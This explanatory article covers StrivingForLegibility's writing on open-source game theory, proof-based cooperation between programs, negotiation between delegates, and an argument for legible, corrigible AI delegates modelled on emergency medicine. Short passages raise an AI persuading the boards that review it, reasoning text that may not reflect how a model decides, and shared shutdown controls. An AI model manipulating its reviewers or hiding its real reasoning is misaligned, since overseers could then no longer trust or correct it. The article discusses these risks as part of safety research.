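# StrivingForLegibility on open-source game theory and cooperation between AI systems

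## What is open-source game theory, and what does StrivingForLegibility use it for?

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which each player delegates its decision to a program, and the programs can read each other's source code before acting. In an ordinary game with simultaneous moves, each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Programs that can read each other's code can work out what the others will do and choose their own moves accordingly. Two such programs can therefore cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary strategic reasoning would lead both players to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code.

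StrivingForLegibility is the pseudonym of an author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The author's 18-post sequence, *Delegative Decision Theory*, is about the question "What sorts of software should we delegate our decision-making to?" GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the first post under 21 December 2023 (GreaterWrong, 2023) and the sixteenth and seventeenth under 26 January 2024 (GreaterWrong, 2024). The sequence opens with the claim that no computer program can be perfectly rational. It then uses emergency medicine as a working example of delegated authority, in which ambulance crews carry out a fixed set of procedures on a doctor's behalf. Next come a post on group choice and agreements between programs, four on how to use powerful optimization safely, and three on threats, bargaining and a benchmark for decision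 theories. The eleventh post introduces open-source games, and the rest of the sequence builds on them, with posts on legibility (how accurately others can reason about what a system will do), justice, and the design of rules and incentives.

The opening claim explains the focus on delegation. A rational player in classical game theory always picks the best available option, so if it is paid more for the right answer to a yes-or-no question, it must answer correctly, whatever the question. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether that program will ever finish running. Any program a person could write will therefore choose wrongly in some cases. The remaining question is which imperfect program a person would want as a delegate. When other people have delegates too, the answer depends partly on what those other programs can find out about that delegate.

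### The Prisoners' Dilemma as a money machine

The standard test case is the Prisoners' Dilemma, which StrivingForLegibility explains with an example borrowed from the game designer Nicky Case. Alice and Bob each have a machine. If Alice puts $100 into hers, $200 comes out of Bob's, and vice versa. They decide at the same time whether to put the money in, which is called cooperating, or keep it, which is called defecting.

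| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice +$100, Bob +$100 | Alice −$100, Bob +$200 |
| **Alice defects** | Alice +$200, Bob −$100 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gains $200 by defecting and only $100 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she breaks even by defecting and loses $100 by cooperating. Cooperation costs her $100 either way, because nothing she puts in comes out of her own machine. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Bob faces the same payoffs, so both keep their money and gain nothing, although each would have gained $100 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice.

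Repeating the game doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both players cooperated for 100 rounds, each would earn $10,000. But in the last round neither has any future cooperation left to withhold, so classically rational players defect then, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Bob can still gamble that Alice will return a favour, and with $10,000 to gain the gamble may be a good one, but it puts his first $100 at risk. StrivingForLegibility is interested in programs that can check whether the other player will cooperate instead of gambling on it.

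### Letting programs play

In the open-source version, Alice and Bob each write a program to play for them. Each program takes the other's text as input and returns a move. The programs play the Prisoners' Dilemma, while the people play a game of choosing programs. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different program alone. Critch and colleagues trace the concept to a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who also showed an easy way to achieve cooperation. Alice submits a program that compares Bob's program with its own text, cooperates if the two match character for character, and defects otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both earn $100. If he submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he earns nothing at best, so he has no reason to switch.

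A stray space in Bob's copy of this program prevents cooperation, as does any difference in programming language. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) judged the matching test too fragile for practical use. A better program would respond to what its counterpart does, regardless of how the counterpart is written.

Simulation looks like the obvious method. Alice's program could run Bob's program, see what it does and copy the move. But suppose Bob's program works the same way. To find out what Bob's program does, Alice's program starts running it. Bob's program, inside that simulation, starts running Alice's, which starts running Bob's again. Every level waits for an answer from the level below, no level ever produces one, and neither program makes a move. (Simulation can work with a more careful design; Critch and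 colleagues cite one by Caspar Oesterheld, who argues that it takes less computation than proof.)

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced simulation with proof. Their best-known program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if none exists. A proof can establish what a program will do without running it, much as a person can see that a program whose only line is "cooperate" will cooperate.

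What happens when FairBot meets FairBot is far from clear at first sight. Each cooperates only on proof that the other will, and it seems that such a proof would have to contain a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. A result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, cuts this regress short. Take a formal proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which is rich enough to express facts about any computer program. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", then it can prove C itself. In the usual notation, where □C means "C has a proof" and ⊢ means "the system proves":

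if ⊢ (□C → C), then ⊢ C.

Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The following argument is close to Critch and colleagues' summary in words.

1. FairBot's code tells it to cooperate on finding a proof that its counterpart cooperates. Here the counterpart is another FairBot, so a proof of C would make C true. The proof system can establish this conditional just by analysing the code.
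2. Write Ψ for the sentence "if this very sentence has a proof, then C". It looks like a trick, but a standard theorem guarantees that the system contains a sentence of this kind.
3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combine that with Ψ itself, and the result is a proof of C.
4. A proof of C makes FairBot cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But this is exactly the content of Ψ, and the reasoning up to this point therefore amounts to a proof of Ψ.
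5. Since Ψ has a proof, C follows. The whole chain is a proof of C, FairBot's search finds it, and both copies cooperate.

The argument assumes only that FairBot would cooperate given a proof of cooperation, not that it does cooperate. The programmer made that assumption true by writing it into the code. The same reasoning cannot show that FairBot defects, because nothing in its code makes it defect when it finds a proof of defection. Even if everything the system proves is true, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that in general, so the argument needs the link between proof and cooperation that FairBot's code supplies.

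Mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If the players chose their moves directly, Alice could switch from cooperating to defecting while Bob's move stayed the same, and get $200 instead of $100. She can't do this in the game of choosing programs, because Bob's FairBot responds to the program she submits. To earn $200, she would need a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, but FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate too. As long as the proof system proves only true things, no program can do this. The most she can get is $100, which her own FairBot already earns, so the pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Players can also reproduce any Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium moves.

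StrivingForLegibility explains what is new in open-source game theory by looking at which players can condition on the other's choice. There are four possibilities: neither player can, only Alice can, only Bob can, or both can. Ordinary game theory covers the first three, and the author calls the fourth a strategic time loop. Players in an ordinary simultaneous game don't see each other's choices when they decide, so a Nash equilibrium is not such a loop, even though each choice in it is best given the other. FairBot does, in effect, see the other player's choice when it decides.

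Some loops have no stable solution. StrivingForLegibility's example is ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If ContrarianBot could prove that a copy of itself cooperates, both would defect and the proof would be false. A sound proof system cannot contain such a proof, so the search fails and ContrarianBot cooperates with itself, although its own proof system cannot prove that it does.

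FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning $100 when it could have earned $200 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which runs an additional proof search and defects against such unconditional cooperators.

### The generous program that defects

StrivingForLegibility's RaifBot reverses FairBot. It defects if it can prove that its counterpart will defect, and otherwise it cooperates. Someone might write it to give the other side the benefit of the doubt. But two RaifBots defect on each other, though most people would expect them to cooperate. Let D be the statement "RaifBot defects against RaifBot". The code guarantees that a proof of D would make D true, so by Löb's theorem D has a proof. Both programs find the proof and defect, so Alice and Bob earn nothing.

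In this pure form, FairBot and RaifBot have unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real machine has. Critch and colleagues proved the corresponding results for programs that check every candidate proof up to k characters long and then give up. Their limited version of FairBot is DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), and their limited version of RaifBot is CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"). The limit matters even against a program that always defects. CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates and loses its money, because the proof that its opponent defects is longer than that, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

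When k is large enough, DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself and CUPOD defects against a copy of itself, as in the unlimited case. The proof uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem that Critch published in 2019. Roughly, suppose the system can show, for all large k, that a statement about k is true if it has a sufficiently short proof. Then the system can prove the statement for all k above some threshold. The allowed proof length only needs to grow in proportion to the logarithm of k, so a search up to k characters leaves ample room.

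Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

The results also don't depend on certainty. In a variant of DUPOC, the program looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is at least nine times in ten when q = 0.95. Other pairings are harder to analyze. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it, even though each program is only a few lines long.

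It is less clear how far these results apply to working software. The theorems hold for "large k" but don't specify how large, and the search in the paper tries all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't depend on the search order, and that if both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They expected that an ordinary retail computer could run the match with a better search, but in 2022 they listed this as an open problem.

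Critch and colleagues' lesson for designers is that a program's apparent niceness can be misleading. CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC, and in one sense it is, since it never defects against a counterpart that cooperates. DUPOC is more guarded and never cooperates with a counterpart that defects. Yet copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, while copies of CUPOD defect. Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that get along mainly because they do not understand each other well. If each is ready to defect once it can predict the other's defection, becoming more transparent may lead them to defect. They suggest that such institutions adopt DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings. More transparency does not help by itself, because how a system uses the information matters at least as much.

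StrivingForLegibility draws a more specific design rule from the same failure. Engineers usually prefer to separate the part of a system that makes predictions from the part that holds its goals. That separation breaks down with RaifBot, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be self-consistent predictions, and which one comes true depends on which one the program searches for. StrivingForLegibility therefore proposes a prediction module that takes the program to analyse, the situation it faces, and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. The module returns a proof of the most preferred output it can establish, or a message explaining why it found none, in which case the delegate falls back on a safe default. StrivingForLegibility wants to use the module for logical handshakes, which are agreements in which each program does its part of a joint policy only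 after verifying that the others will do theirs.

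## How would programs that can read each other make and keep agreements?

FairBot only settles whether two programs will both cooperate in a game with two moves. A logical handshake applies the same kind of test to a joint policy, which specifies what every player does in every situation that can arise in the game. If Alice and Bob submit programs called AliceBot and BobBot, the handshake goes as follows.

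1. Each program works out how the other ranks outcomes for the group as a whole. StrivingForLegibility calls this ranking rule a system's social choice theory. It can differ from how Alice or Bob would rank the same outcomes for themselves.
2. If the two rules match, each program looks for the joint policy that ranks highest. If several policies tie for first place, the programs also need the same tie-breaking rule.
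3. Each program checks that the other will carry out its part of that policy. It does this with the proof-searching prediction module described above, which the author calls a logical crystal ball.
4. If the check succeeds, each program does its part. Otherwise it does something else, such as playing its part of a Nash equilibrium that ranks well for the group.

In the money-machine game, this fallback is mutual defection. If the handshake fails, Alice and Bob each miss out on $100 they could have earned, but neither loses money to the other.

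StrivingForLegibility compares the handshake with a traffic light. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both do the same thing, they get nothing. Drivers who randomize independently, each going straight two-thirds of the time, average 2/3 each. A light that randomly signals one to go straight and the other to swerve raises the average to 1.5, and neither driver gains by disobeying it. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, signalling both players to cooperate wouldn't work, because each would still gain by defecting. A handshake does work there, because a program that defects loses the other's cooperation.

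The theorems of Barasz, Christiano and colleagues cover the third and fourth steps for the Prisoners' Dilemma, where everyone can see which joint policy is best. For games in general, the handshake has only been outlined. StrivingForLegibility gives no procedure for establishing that two differently written programs rank outcomes the same way. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, for much the same reason that none can tell which programs will finish running. The programmers would have to write their ranking rules so that other programs could easily compare them.

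Some players can make an agreement without the others. Suppose players A, B and C have two options each. A and B share a social choice theory, and all three know that C does not share it. A and B can still perform a handshake and act as a single player with four options, facing C's two. They might pursue what is best for all three or only for themselves, depending on how their programmers designed them. C may be unable to tell that they are coordinating. If all three share the theory, no strategic conflict remains and the game becomes a search for the best joint policy. That search can still be extremely hard, because the number of joint policies grows faster than exponentially with the size of the game.

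The author's later sequence, *Geometric Utilitarianism*, studies one candidate for the shared rule. The rule is named after the geometric mean and multiplies people's utilities together, whereas ordinary utilitarianism adds them. The sequence's introduction recommends the approach to readers who care about fairness and consent and want to align systems with the interests of many people.

### Using one game as leverage in another

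A handshake requires each program to see what the other will do. StrivingForLegibility calls this ability logical line-of-sight and argues that having it in one game can help the programs cooperate in another game where they can't see each other.

The simplest version involves no programs. Alice and Bob play the money-machine game and then an Ultimatum Game for $1,000. A coin flip decides which of them proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets any of the $1,000. Alice's policy is to split the money equally if Bob cooperated in the first game, but to insist on $700 for herself if he defected while she cooperated. Defecting would earn Bob an extra $100 in the first game but cost him $200 in the second, so he does better by cooperating. If Bob adopts the same policy, each of them ends up with $600. StrivingForLegibility calls this leverage, because Alice has something Bob wants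 and gives it to him only if he does what she wants.

Suppose only one of the two games is played. Alice and Bob submit their programs first. With probability p, the programs play the money-machine game without seeing each other's code. Otherwise they play the Ultimatum Game with full access to each other's code. In this open game, AliceBot can compute what BobBot *would have done* in the closed one and set its demands accordingly. Bob knows this when he writes his program, so he has a reason to make it cooperate in the closed game, even though AliceBot can only collect compensation when the closed game isn't played.

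The size of the compensation follows from a short calculation, if both players value each extra dollar equally. When both programs would cooperate, Alice's expected payoff is

100p + 500(1 − p).

If BobBot would defect and AliceBot takes an extra x dollars in the open game, her expected payoff is

−100p + (500 + x)(1 − p).

The two are equal when x(1 − p) = 200p, so the compensation that makes her whole is

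x = 200p/(1 − p).

With a fair coin this comes to $200, the same as when the games follow one another. As p rises, AliceBot has fewer chances to collect, so it must take more each time. AliceBot already receives $500 when BobBot cooperates, so it can take at most $500 more. x reaches $500 at p = 5/7, and above that probability Alice can't recover her full expected loss. StrivingForLegibility instead puts the limit at p = 5/6, where x reaches $1,000, the whole amount available.

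The threshold of 5/6 is still correct for deterrence. Alice loses $200 when Bob defects, but Bob gains only $100, so AliceBot needs to take 100p/(1 − p) to cancel his gain. This smaller amount reaches the $500 limit at p = 5/6.

| Chance of the closed game | Extra needed to compensate Alice | Extra needed to cancel Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $200 | $100 |
| 5/7 | $500 | $250 |
| 5/6 | $1,000 (impossible) | $500 |

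Between 5/7 and 5/6, then, Alice can make defection unprofitable for Bob, but she can't be fully compensated if he writes a program that defects anyway.

Even below 5/7, Alice is compensated only on average. If the closed game comes up and BobBot defects, she loses $100 and never gets it back. To rule this out, she would need collateral that she and Bob both value and that she can take if he doesn't cooperate. An escrow service or a legal system could hold it so that she can't take it if he cooperates.

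In *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, StrivingForLegibility treats Bob's defection as creating a debt of limited size. The aim is to repair the harm and prevent a repetition, not to make Bob suffer. For example, if someone gains $100,000 by causing another person a $20,000 loss, the author suggests repaying the $20,000 and splitting the remaining $80,000 equally. A commenter objected that repayment is often not enough, because thieves who are rarely caught must pay for more than the one theft to make theft unprofitable, and they often can't afford to. The coin-flip example has both problems, since the required compensation rises as the chance of collecting it falls and eventually exceeds what Bob has to lose.

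The same commenter argued that the sequence leaves out power, because StrivingForLegibility picks games whose symmetry makes fairness enforceable. StrivingForLegibility agreed that if Alice alone decides how to divide $100 and nothing else is at stake, a selfish Alice keeps it all, but replied that even selfish agents have reasons to build mechanisms that enforce good treatment, and that most people are not entirely selfish. That may be true, but it doesn't give leverage to someone with nothing to offer or withhold.

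### When the programs disagree about what is fair

Alice's policy in the leverage example assumes that an equal split is fair. In other games the fair outcome is less obvious. For bargaining, StrivingForLegibility currently favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, but acknowledges that different axioms lead to different solutions. Two well-meaning programmers could therefore easily give their programs incompatible definitions of fairness.

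The author handles such disagreements with probabilistic rejection, a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described in his novel *Project Lawful*. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the rule with an Ultimatum Game for $10. If the proposer offers a 6:4 split when 5:5 would be fair, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly below $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would have earned for certain. In general, if the responder thinks the proposer deserves f dollars and the proposer tries to keep a larger amount, k, the responder accepts with a probability just below f/k. The proposer's expected payoff is therefore just below f, however large the demand.

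In classical game theory, a responder should accept any positive offer, since even a penny is better than nothing. But if proposers know that a program will accept a penny, they will offer it a penny. Occasionally rejecting an offer costs the responder money at the time, but gives proposers a reason to make better offers.

Suppose Alice and Bob each believe they deserve $60 out of $100. Alice proposes to keep $60 and offers Bob $40. Bob thinks her fair share is $40, so BobBot accepts with a probability just under 40/60, about two-thirds. On average, Alice gets just under $40 and Bob just under $26.67, so about a third of the money is wasted. If both had insisted on $60 and always rejected less, they would have received nothing.

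The commenter on the justice post objected that the rule only works if the proposer knows about it, and that a simple commitment to reject unfair offers could influence such a proposer just as well. The first objection doesn't apply when programs can read each other's source code, because AliceBot can read BobBot's rule before making an offer. StrivingForLegibility answered the second with the $60 example, where two simple commitments would destroy the whole $100.

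The rule only partly discourages exaggeration. If Alice insists on an equal split and Bob inflates his demand to $60, BobBot accepts her $50 only about 80 per cent of the time, so his expected share falls from $50 to $40. But if Alice makes the best response to Bob's rule, she offers him the full $60 and his exaggeration pays. The rule therefore protects Alice only if her program is also set up to forgo money. Each side may still be tempted to enter a commitment race, hurrying to bind itself before it learns what the other has done.

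### A simulated negotiation

Programs that disagree about fairness could also negotiate without a real meeting. A program with enough computing power can simulate an auction, a vote or a negotiation, and then act on the result as if the event had taken place. The simulated event has real consequences if the other program can verify that the first will act on the result.

Such a negotiation produces a logical commitment. Write Π for the set of all policies AliceBot could carry out. A logical commitment is a subset Φ of Π, together with a guarantee, which other programs can verify, that AliceBot will choose only from Φ. If Φ is all of Π, AliceBot has promised nothing, and if Φ contains a single policy, it has promised to carry out that policy. A joint commitment restricts the joint policies of several players in the same way. Either kind of commitment can be conditional, as FairBot's is.

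StrivingForLegibility illustrates the idea in *To Boldly Code*, a short story in which AliceBot and BobBot face an unspecified game G. Alice has designed AliceBot to simulate a second game, N(G), in which the two programs negotiate over what to do in G. Each program therefore has an Implementer copy that will act in the real game and a Negotiator copy that exists only in the simulation. Negotiator AliceBot opens by offering to discuss joint commitments and listing the conditions that Implementer AliceBot will check before honouring one.

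Bob has designed BobBot to model a different negotiation. The copy of AliceBot in Bob's version detects that its Implementer won't act on the result, so it returns an error message instead of making promises it wouldn't keep. BobBot then analyses AliceBot's code and discovers that AliceBot is basing its decision on N(G). BobBot can do this because legibility makes logical line-of-sight transitive, so if it can reason accurately about AliceBot, it can also reason about whatever AliceBot is reasoning about. Both copies of BobBot now know that N(G) is the negotiation that matters.

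Negotiator BobBot replies that Implementer BobBot will honour a commitment only after verifying three conditions:

- AliceBot gave the Negotiator all the relevant information.
- AliceBot will carry out its own part.
- The commitment is fair by a standard that Bob wrote, without knowing Alice's.

By Alice's standard of fairness, Bob's is slightly biased towards him, as if he had offered her only $48 out of $100. AliceBot's conditions already limit Bob's gains to whatever BobBot allows Alice, and each side subtracts a small penalty to encourage agreement about what is fair. Both therefore receive the equivalent of $47.98. If BobBot had allowed Alice $50, Bob could have received $50 too, so his biased standard costs him $2.02. Together they get $95.96 of a possible $100, which is the story's figure of about 96 per cent.

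Finally, the Implementers confirm that the conditions hold, then act. Alice and Bob each receive a message announcing a successful logical handshake and a surplus of $959,608,188.31, and warning that economic efficiency is at 96 per cent. The two turn out to belong to different civilizations, and their programs have made a treaty without exchanging any real messages.

Conditional cooperation between programs has a basis in existing theory, and the arithmetic of the story's caps is simple. But BobBot's code analysis succeeds quickly because the plot requires it to, and the story doesn't specify the rules of the negotiation or prove that neither side could gain by adding further conditions. The story also points out a disadvantage of negotiating without contact. If the programs could communicate, they could combine their computing power and divide the search for good joint policies. Since they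 can't, each must follow the whole negotiation alone, and the weaker computer limits how much they can work out.

### Putting agreements together

In the final post of *Delegative Decision Theory*, StrivingForLegibility proposes linking many imaginary negotiations into "counterfactual mechanism networks". Each negotiation further narrows the set of joint policies. Each agreement becomes the new baseline, and any later agreement must be one that everyone prefers to it. For example, Alice might refuse to discuss trade until there is a peace treaty, because selling iron to raiders who will forge it into weapons against her would be self-defeating. Peace might only become attractive after both sides have ruled out the most destructive weapons.

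A prerequisite can offer alternatives. Alice might require one of several peace agreements and one of several property agreements before she will trade. The author compares this with how a web browser sets up a secure connection. The browser sends a list of encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one or closes the connection. Either side can add a new method without breaking the arrangement, as long as they still have one in common. StrivingForLegibility especially wants many alternative routes to peace, because failure there is so damaging. But the prerequisites shouldn't form a circle. If Alice won't negotiate A before B is settled, or B before A is settled, she will never negotiate either.

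The stakes also affect how a program should respond to an unfair offer. Under the probabilistic rejection rule, someone who wants an equal split should accept 52:48 with a probability just below 50/52, or about 96 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent chance of rejection may be acceptable when a few dollars are at stake, but not when rejection means war. For peace treaties, StrivingForLegibility suggests accepting a somewhat unfair agreement and recovering the loss later by demanding more in, for example, trade negotiations. This again works only if the disadvantaged side has something the other will want later. StrivingForLegibility would still have a program reject morally unacceptable treaties every time.

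StrivingForLegibility lists four conditions under which programs can skip all this and perform a direct handshake on the best joint policy:

- They can all model each other accurately.
- They share a social choice theory.
- They can feasibly find the best joint policy.
- They all prefer that policy to what they would get without an agreement.

The networks are meant for cases where only the first condition holds. Programs that can't find the best joint policy may still be able to agree that it doesn't involve wasting resources on a war. This is a plausible way to work on a hard problem in stages, but the author doesn't prove that the stages end near the best outcome, or that programs with different designs will settle on the same network to negotiate in. In *To Boldly Code*, AliceBot and BobBot settle on the same one because BobBot can analyse AliceBot's code and adapt, which depends entirely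 on the first condition.

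## Why would this make AI safer, and do present AI systems allow it?

In *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, StrivingForLegibility describes the whole sequence as a search for a reliable way to build highly capable software safely. The argument for delegates that can read each other runs through several posts and has four premises:

1. Software is dangerous when it wants things that conflict with what people want and is good at getting them.
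2. Programmers can write a decision procedure into software that wants nothing.
3. They can restrict such software to approved actions and verify that it keeps to them.
4. Programs that can verify one another can also cooperate, so they can represent people whose interests conflict.

If all four hold, people could delegate difficult decisions, including negotiations, without creating a capable agent with goals of its own. StrivingForLegibility knows of no other safe way to write software that is arbitrarily good at solving problems.

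The safety argument covers only software that turns against everyone. Microphones and network routers have no goals, and StrivingForLegibility points out that nobody fears they will end humanity. But an attacker can take over a badly designed router, and an extortionist could use a negotiating program that has no goals of its own. Preventing such misuse requires other safeguards.

### Emergency medicine as a model

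StrivingForLegibility models safe delegation on the emergency medical technician. Technicians aren't licensed to practise medicine, but they are authorised to give a fixed list of treatments on behalf of a doctor, called the medical director. In Alameda County, California, the field manual has 186 pages on what crews should do in different situations. Technicians don't weigh the evidence for each treatment themselves, because doctors and public bodies have already done so.

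A technician's scope of practice lists every treatment they may give on their own authority. Each treatment has indications, which must all be present, and may have contraindications, which must all be absent. A patient who is unresponsive, isn't breathing and has no pulse meets the indications for cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A valid Do Not Resuscitate order shown by a relative is a contraindication. When the manual doesn't cover a situation, the crew can call the director, who may authorize treatments that technicians couldn't choose alone. If nobody answers, they stay within their scope of practice. Afterwards they write a report, which hospitals, courts and the people who revise the manual can use.

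A software delegate built this way would have a list of approved actions, conditions for each, a way to ask for instructions, a safe default and a log. An automated defibrillator already works much like this, since it measures the patient's heart rhythm and checks whether a shock is indicated. StrivingForLegibility also wants delegates to be corrigible, meaning they follow valid instructions from authorized people and don't resist being switched off or reprogrammed.

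One commenter objected that a superintelligent system would understand medicine far better than any director, and could devise treatments with all kinds of side effects. StrivingForLegibility replied that nobody in medicine may invent a treatment and start using it. An ethics board has to approve a trial and regulators have to approve the treatment before directors can add it to their manuals. For AI, StrivingForLegibility favours Comprehensive AI Services, researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for many narrow systems that each do a bounded task. One system might propose a treatment and others might help design the trial.

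This makes it easier to restrict the system that carries out a treatment, but the reviewers still have a hard problem. A trial measures only the effects its designers thought to look for, and a system that knows more than the board may also be good at persuading it. Another commenter, a former lifeguard, said he had followed his procedures partly because he feared legal trouble and had no access to other equipment. Fear of lawsuits wouldn't restrain software, but programmers can limit its access to tools.

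*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal reason to prefer bounded delegation. It models a person and an AI system that both maximize expected utility, where the person is unsure what the system believes and values. She can rationally hand over every possible decision only if she expects that learning the system's beliefs and values would bring her to agree with its preferences between actions, but she can hand over one kind of decision under much weaker conditions.

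Their example is a bet on rain, here with prices in dollars. Alice thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, and she will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Her AI system will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she believes it is so overcautious that 60 means certain rain and 40 means none. At 50 cents, Alice would break even on average if she bought the ticket herself. The system buys it only when rain is coming, so she gains 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average. At 90 cents, the system wrongly refuses the ticket even when rain is certain, but Alice would have refused it too. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating, though she wouldn't trust the system with every decision.

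This supports the ambulance model even if the software has goals, because limited delegation can tolerate some misalignment. But Herrmann and colleagues also show that the limits matter, because a system with options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, will face different decisions from those its owner would have faced. It could share her judgement and still lead her into worse situations.

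### Keeping the search small

A delegate that only follows a manual can't find solutions that the manual leaves out. StrivingForLegibility therefore allows some optimization, which means searching a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. But the score may not capture what people want. For example, if a government pays for dead cobras in order to reduce their number, some people will breed cobras. A more powerful search can make this worse, because it is better at finding candidates that score well but aren't what people want.

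Fitting a straight line to data is also optimization, and nobody worries about it. *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) attributes the difference to legibility. People can be confident in a search when they understand how it works, what it scores and which candidates it considers, ideally well enough to prove that none of the candidates is unsafe.

*Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* turns this into design rules. Programmers should remove unsafe candidates before the search starts. For example, a thermostat can raise the temperature without having the option to start a fire in the living room. A list of permitted candidates is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because forgetting a candidate then excludes a useful option rather than allowing a dangerous one. The search should take up as little of the system as possible, and people should still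 check its results.

When a task needs a program that nobody understands, StrivingForLegibility would use that program to model the world and leave the choice of action to ordinary code. For example, a robot could use an opaque network to build a three-dimensional model of a room from camera footage, then navigate with a program that people can read. Engineers can compare the model with the real room. They can also prove things about the navigation program, but those proofs assume that the model is accurate. If the network leaves a person out of the model, the robot may still hit them, even though its navigation program has been verified.

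### Can a program negotiate well and want nothing?

StrivingForLegibility distinguishes mechanisms, which follow a known policy, from agents, which choose policies for their consequences. The programs that perform logical handshakes don't fit neatly into either category. They search for the joint policy that ranks highest for the group, and StrivingForLegibility notes in a post on optimization that game theory defines a rational agent as one that picks the highest-scoring option.

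A chess program can plan very well without being dangerous. It has an objective in some sense, but it searches only over moves on the board, so its plans never include stopping someone from unplugging the computer. A negotiating program is harder to confine because a peace treaty is about events in the real world. To predict whether the other side will comply, the program needs to model people and institutions, and it may also need to model what happens if someone switches it off. The claim that such a program wants nothing therefore depends heavily on whether its designers can write a good list of approved actions.

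Commitments make this harder. BobBot can't rely on AliceBot's promises if Alice can reprogram AliceBot whenever she likes, but if she can't, AliceBot is no longer corrigible. StrivingForLegibility comes closest to an answer in *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks*, in its discussion of Drexler's "active shields". These are automatic defences, such as a space platform that shoots down any mass launch of missiles, whichever side fired them. Every party could inspect and approve the whole design, and a minimum number of them would have to sign before anyone could change it or shut it down.

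A treaty program could work the same way. Alice couldn't secretly withdraw from the agreement, but she and Bob could stop the program together. This preserves human control, but it is a weaker safeguard than a medical director who can overrule the crew, because neither person could stop the program alone. StrivingForLegibility admits that deploying an active shield would probably feel risky.

### Reading a neural network

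The argument so far depends on delegates being programs people can read. The leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the network, but they can't tell what it will do by reading them. StrivingForLegibility advises against deploying such programs and calls the usual way of building them "basically a recipe for disaster".

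Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) uses AlphaGo to illustrate the problem. The program plays the board game Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search produces a sequence of expected positions that can be used to justify a move, but the network's output has no such natural explanation.

StrivingForLegibility argues that recurrent neural networks, which feed their results back into later steps, can implement arbitrary programs, so people can't prove them safe as a class. The same is true of Python programs, but some individual Python programs are easy to verify. A particular network running for a fixed number of steps is just a long calculation. Existing tools can prove limited facts about some networks, such as that tiny changes to a certain image won't alter its classification. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody knows how to express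 "keeps its agreements" as a mathematical condition on their weights.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, which people or weaker models can check for mistakes. Checking helps only to the extent that the text reflects how the model reaches its decision. It may be safer to have the model write a short program to act as the delegate. People and other programs can then study the delegate without understanding the network that wrote it.

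### AI that writes and checks programs

StrivingForLegibility cites the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that software can analyse other software. Teams entered systems that found, exploited and repaired security flaws in programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, built a formal model of each program and traced the possible paths from input to output, without needing the source code.

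Organizations including Cloudflare and the US military have since used Mayhem to find thousands of bugs in their own code. One bad input is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but to verify that BobBot will keep a treaty, AliceBot needs to know what BobBot will do in every situation the treaty covers.

A proof can cover every situation, so proof checkers are more relevant to handshakes than bug-finders are. Lean, for example, mechanically checks each step of a mathematical proof, so mathematicians can rely on the result without trusting whoever found it.

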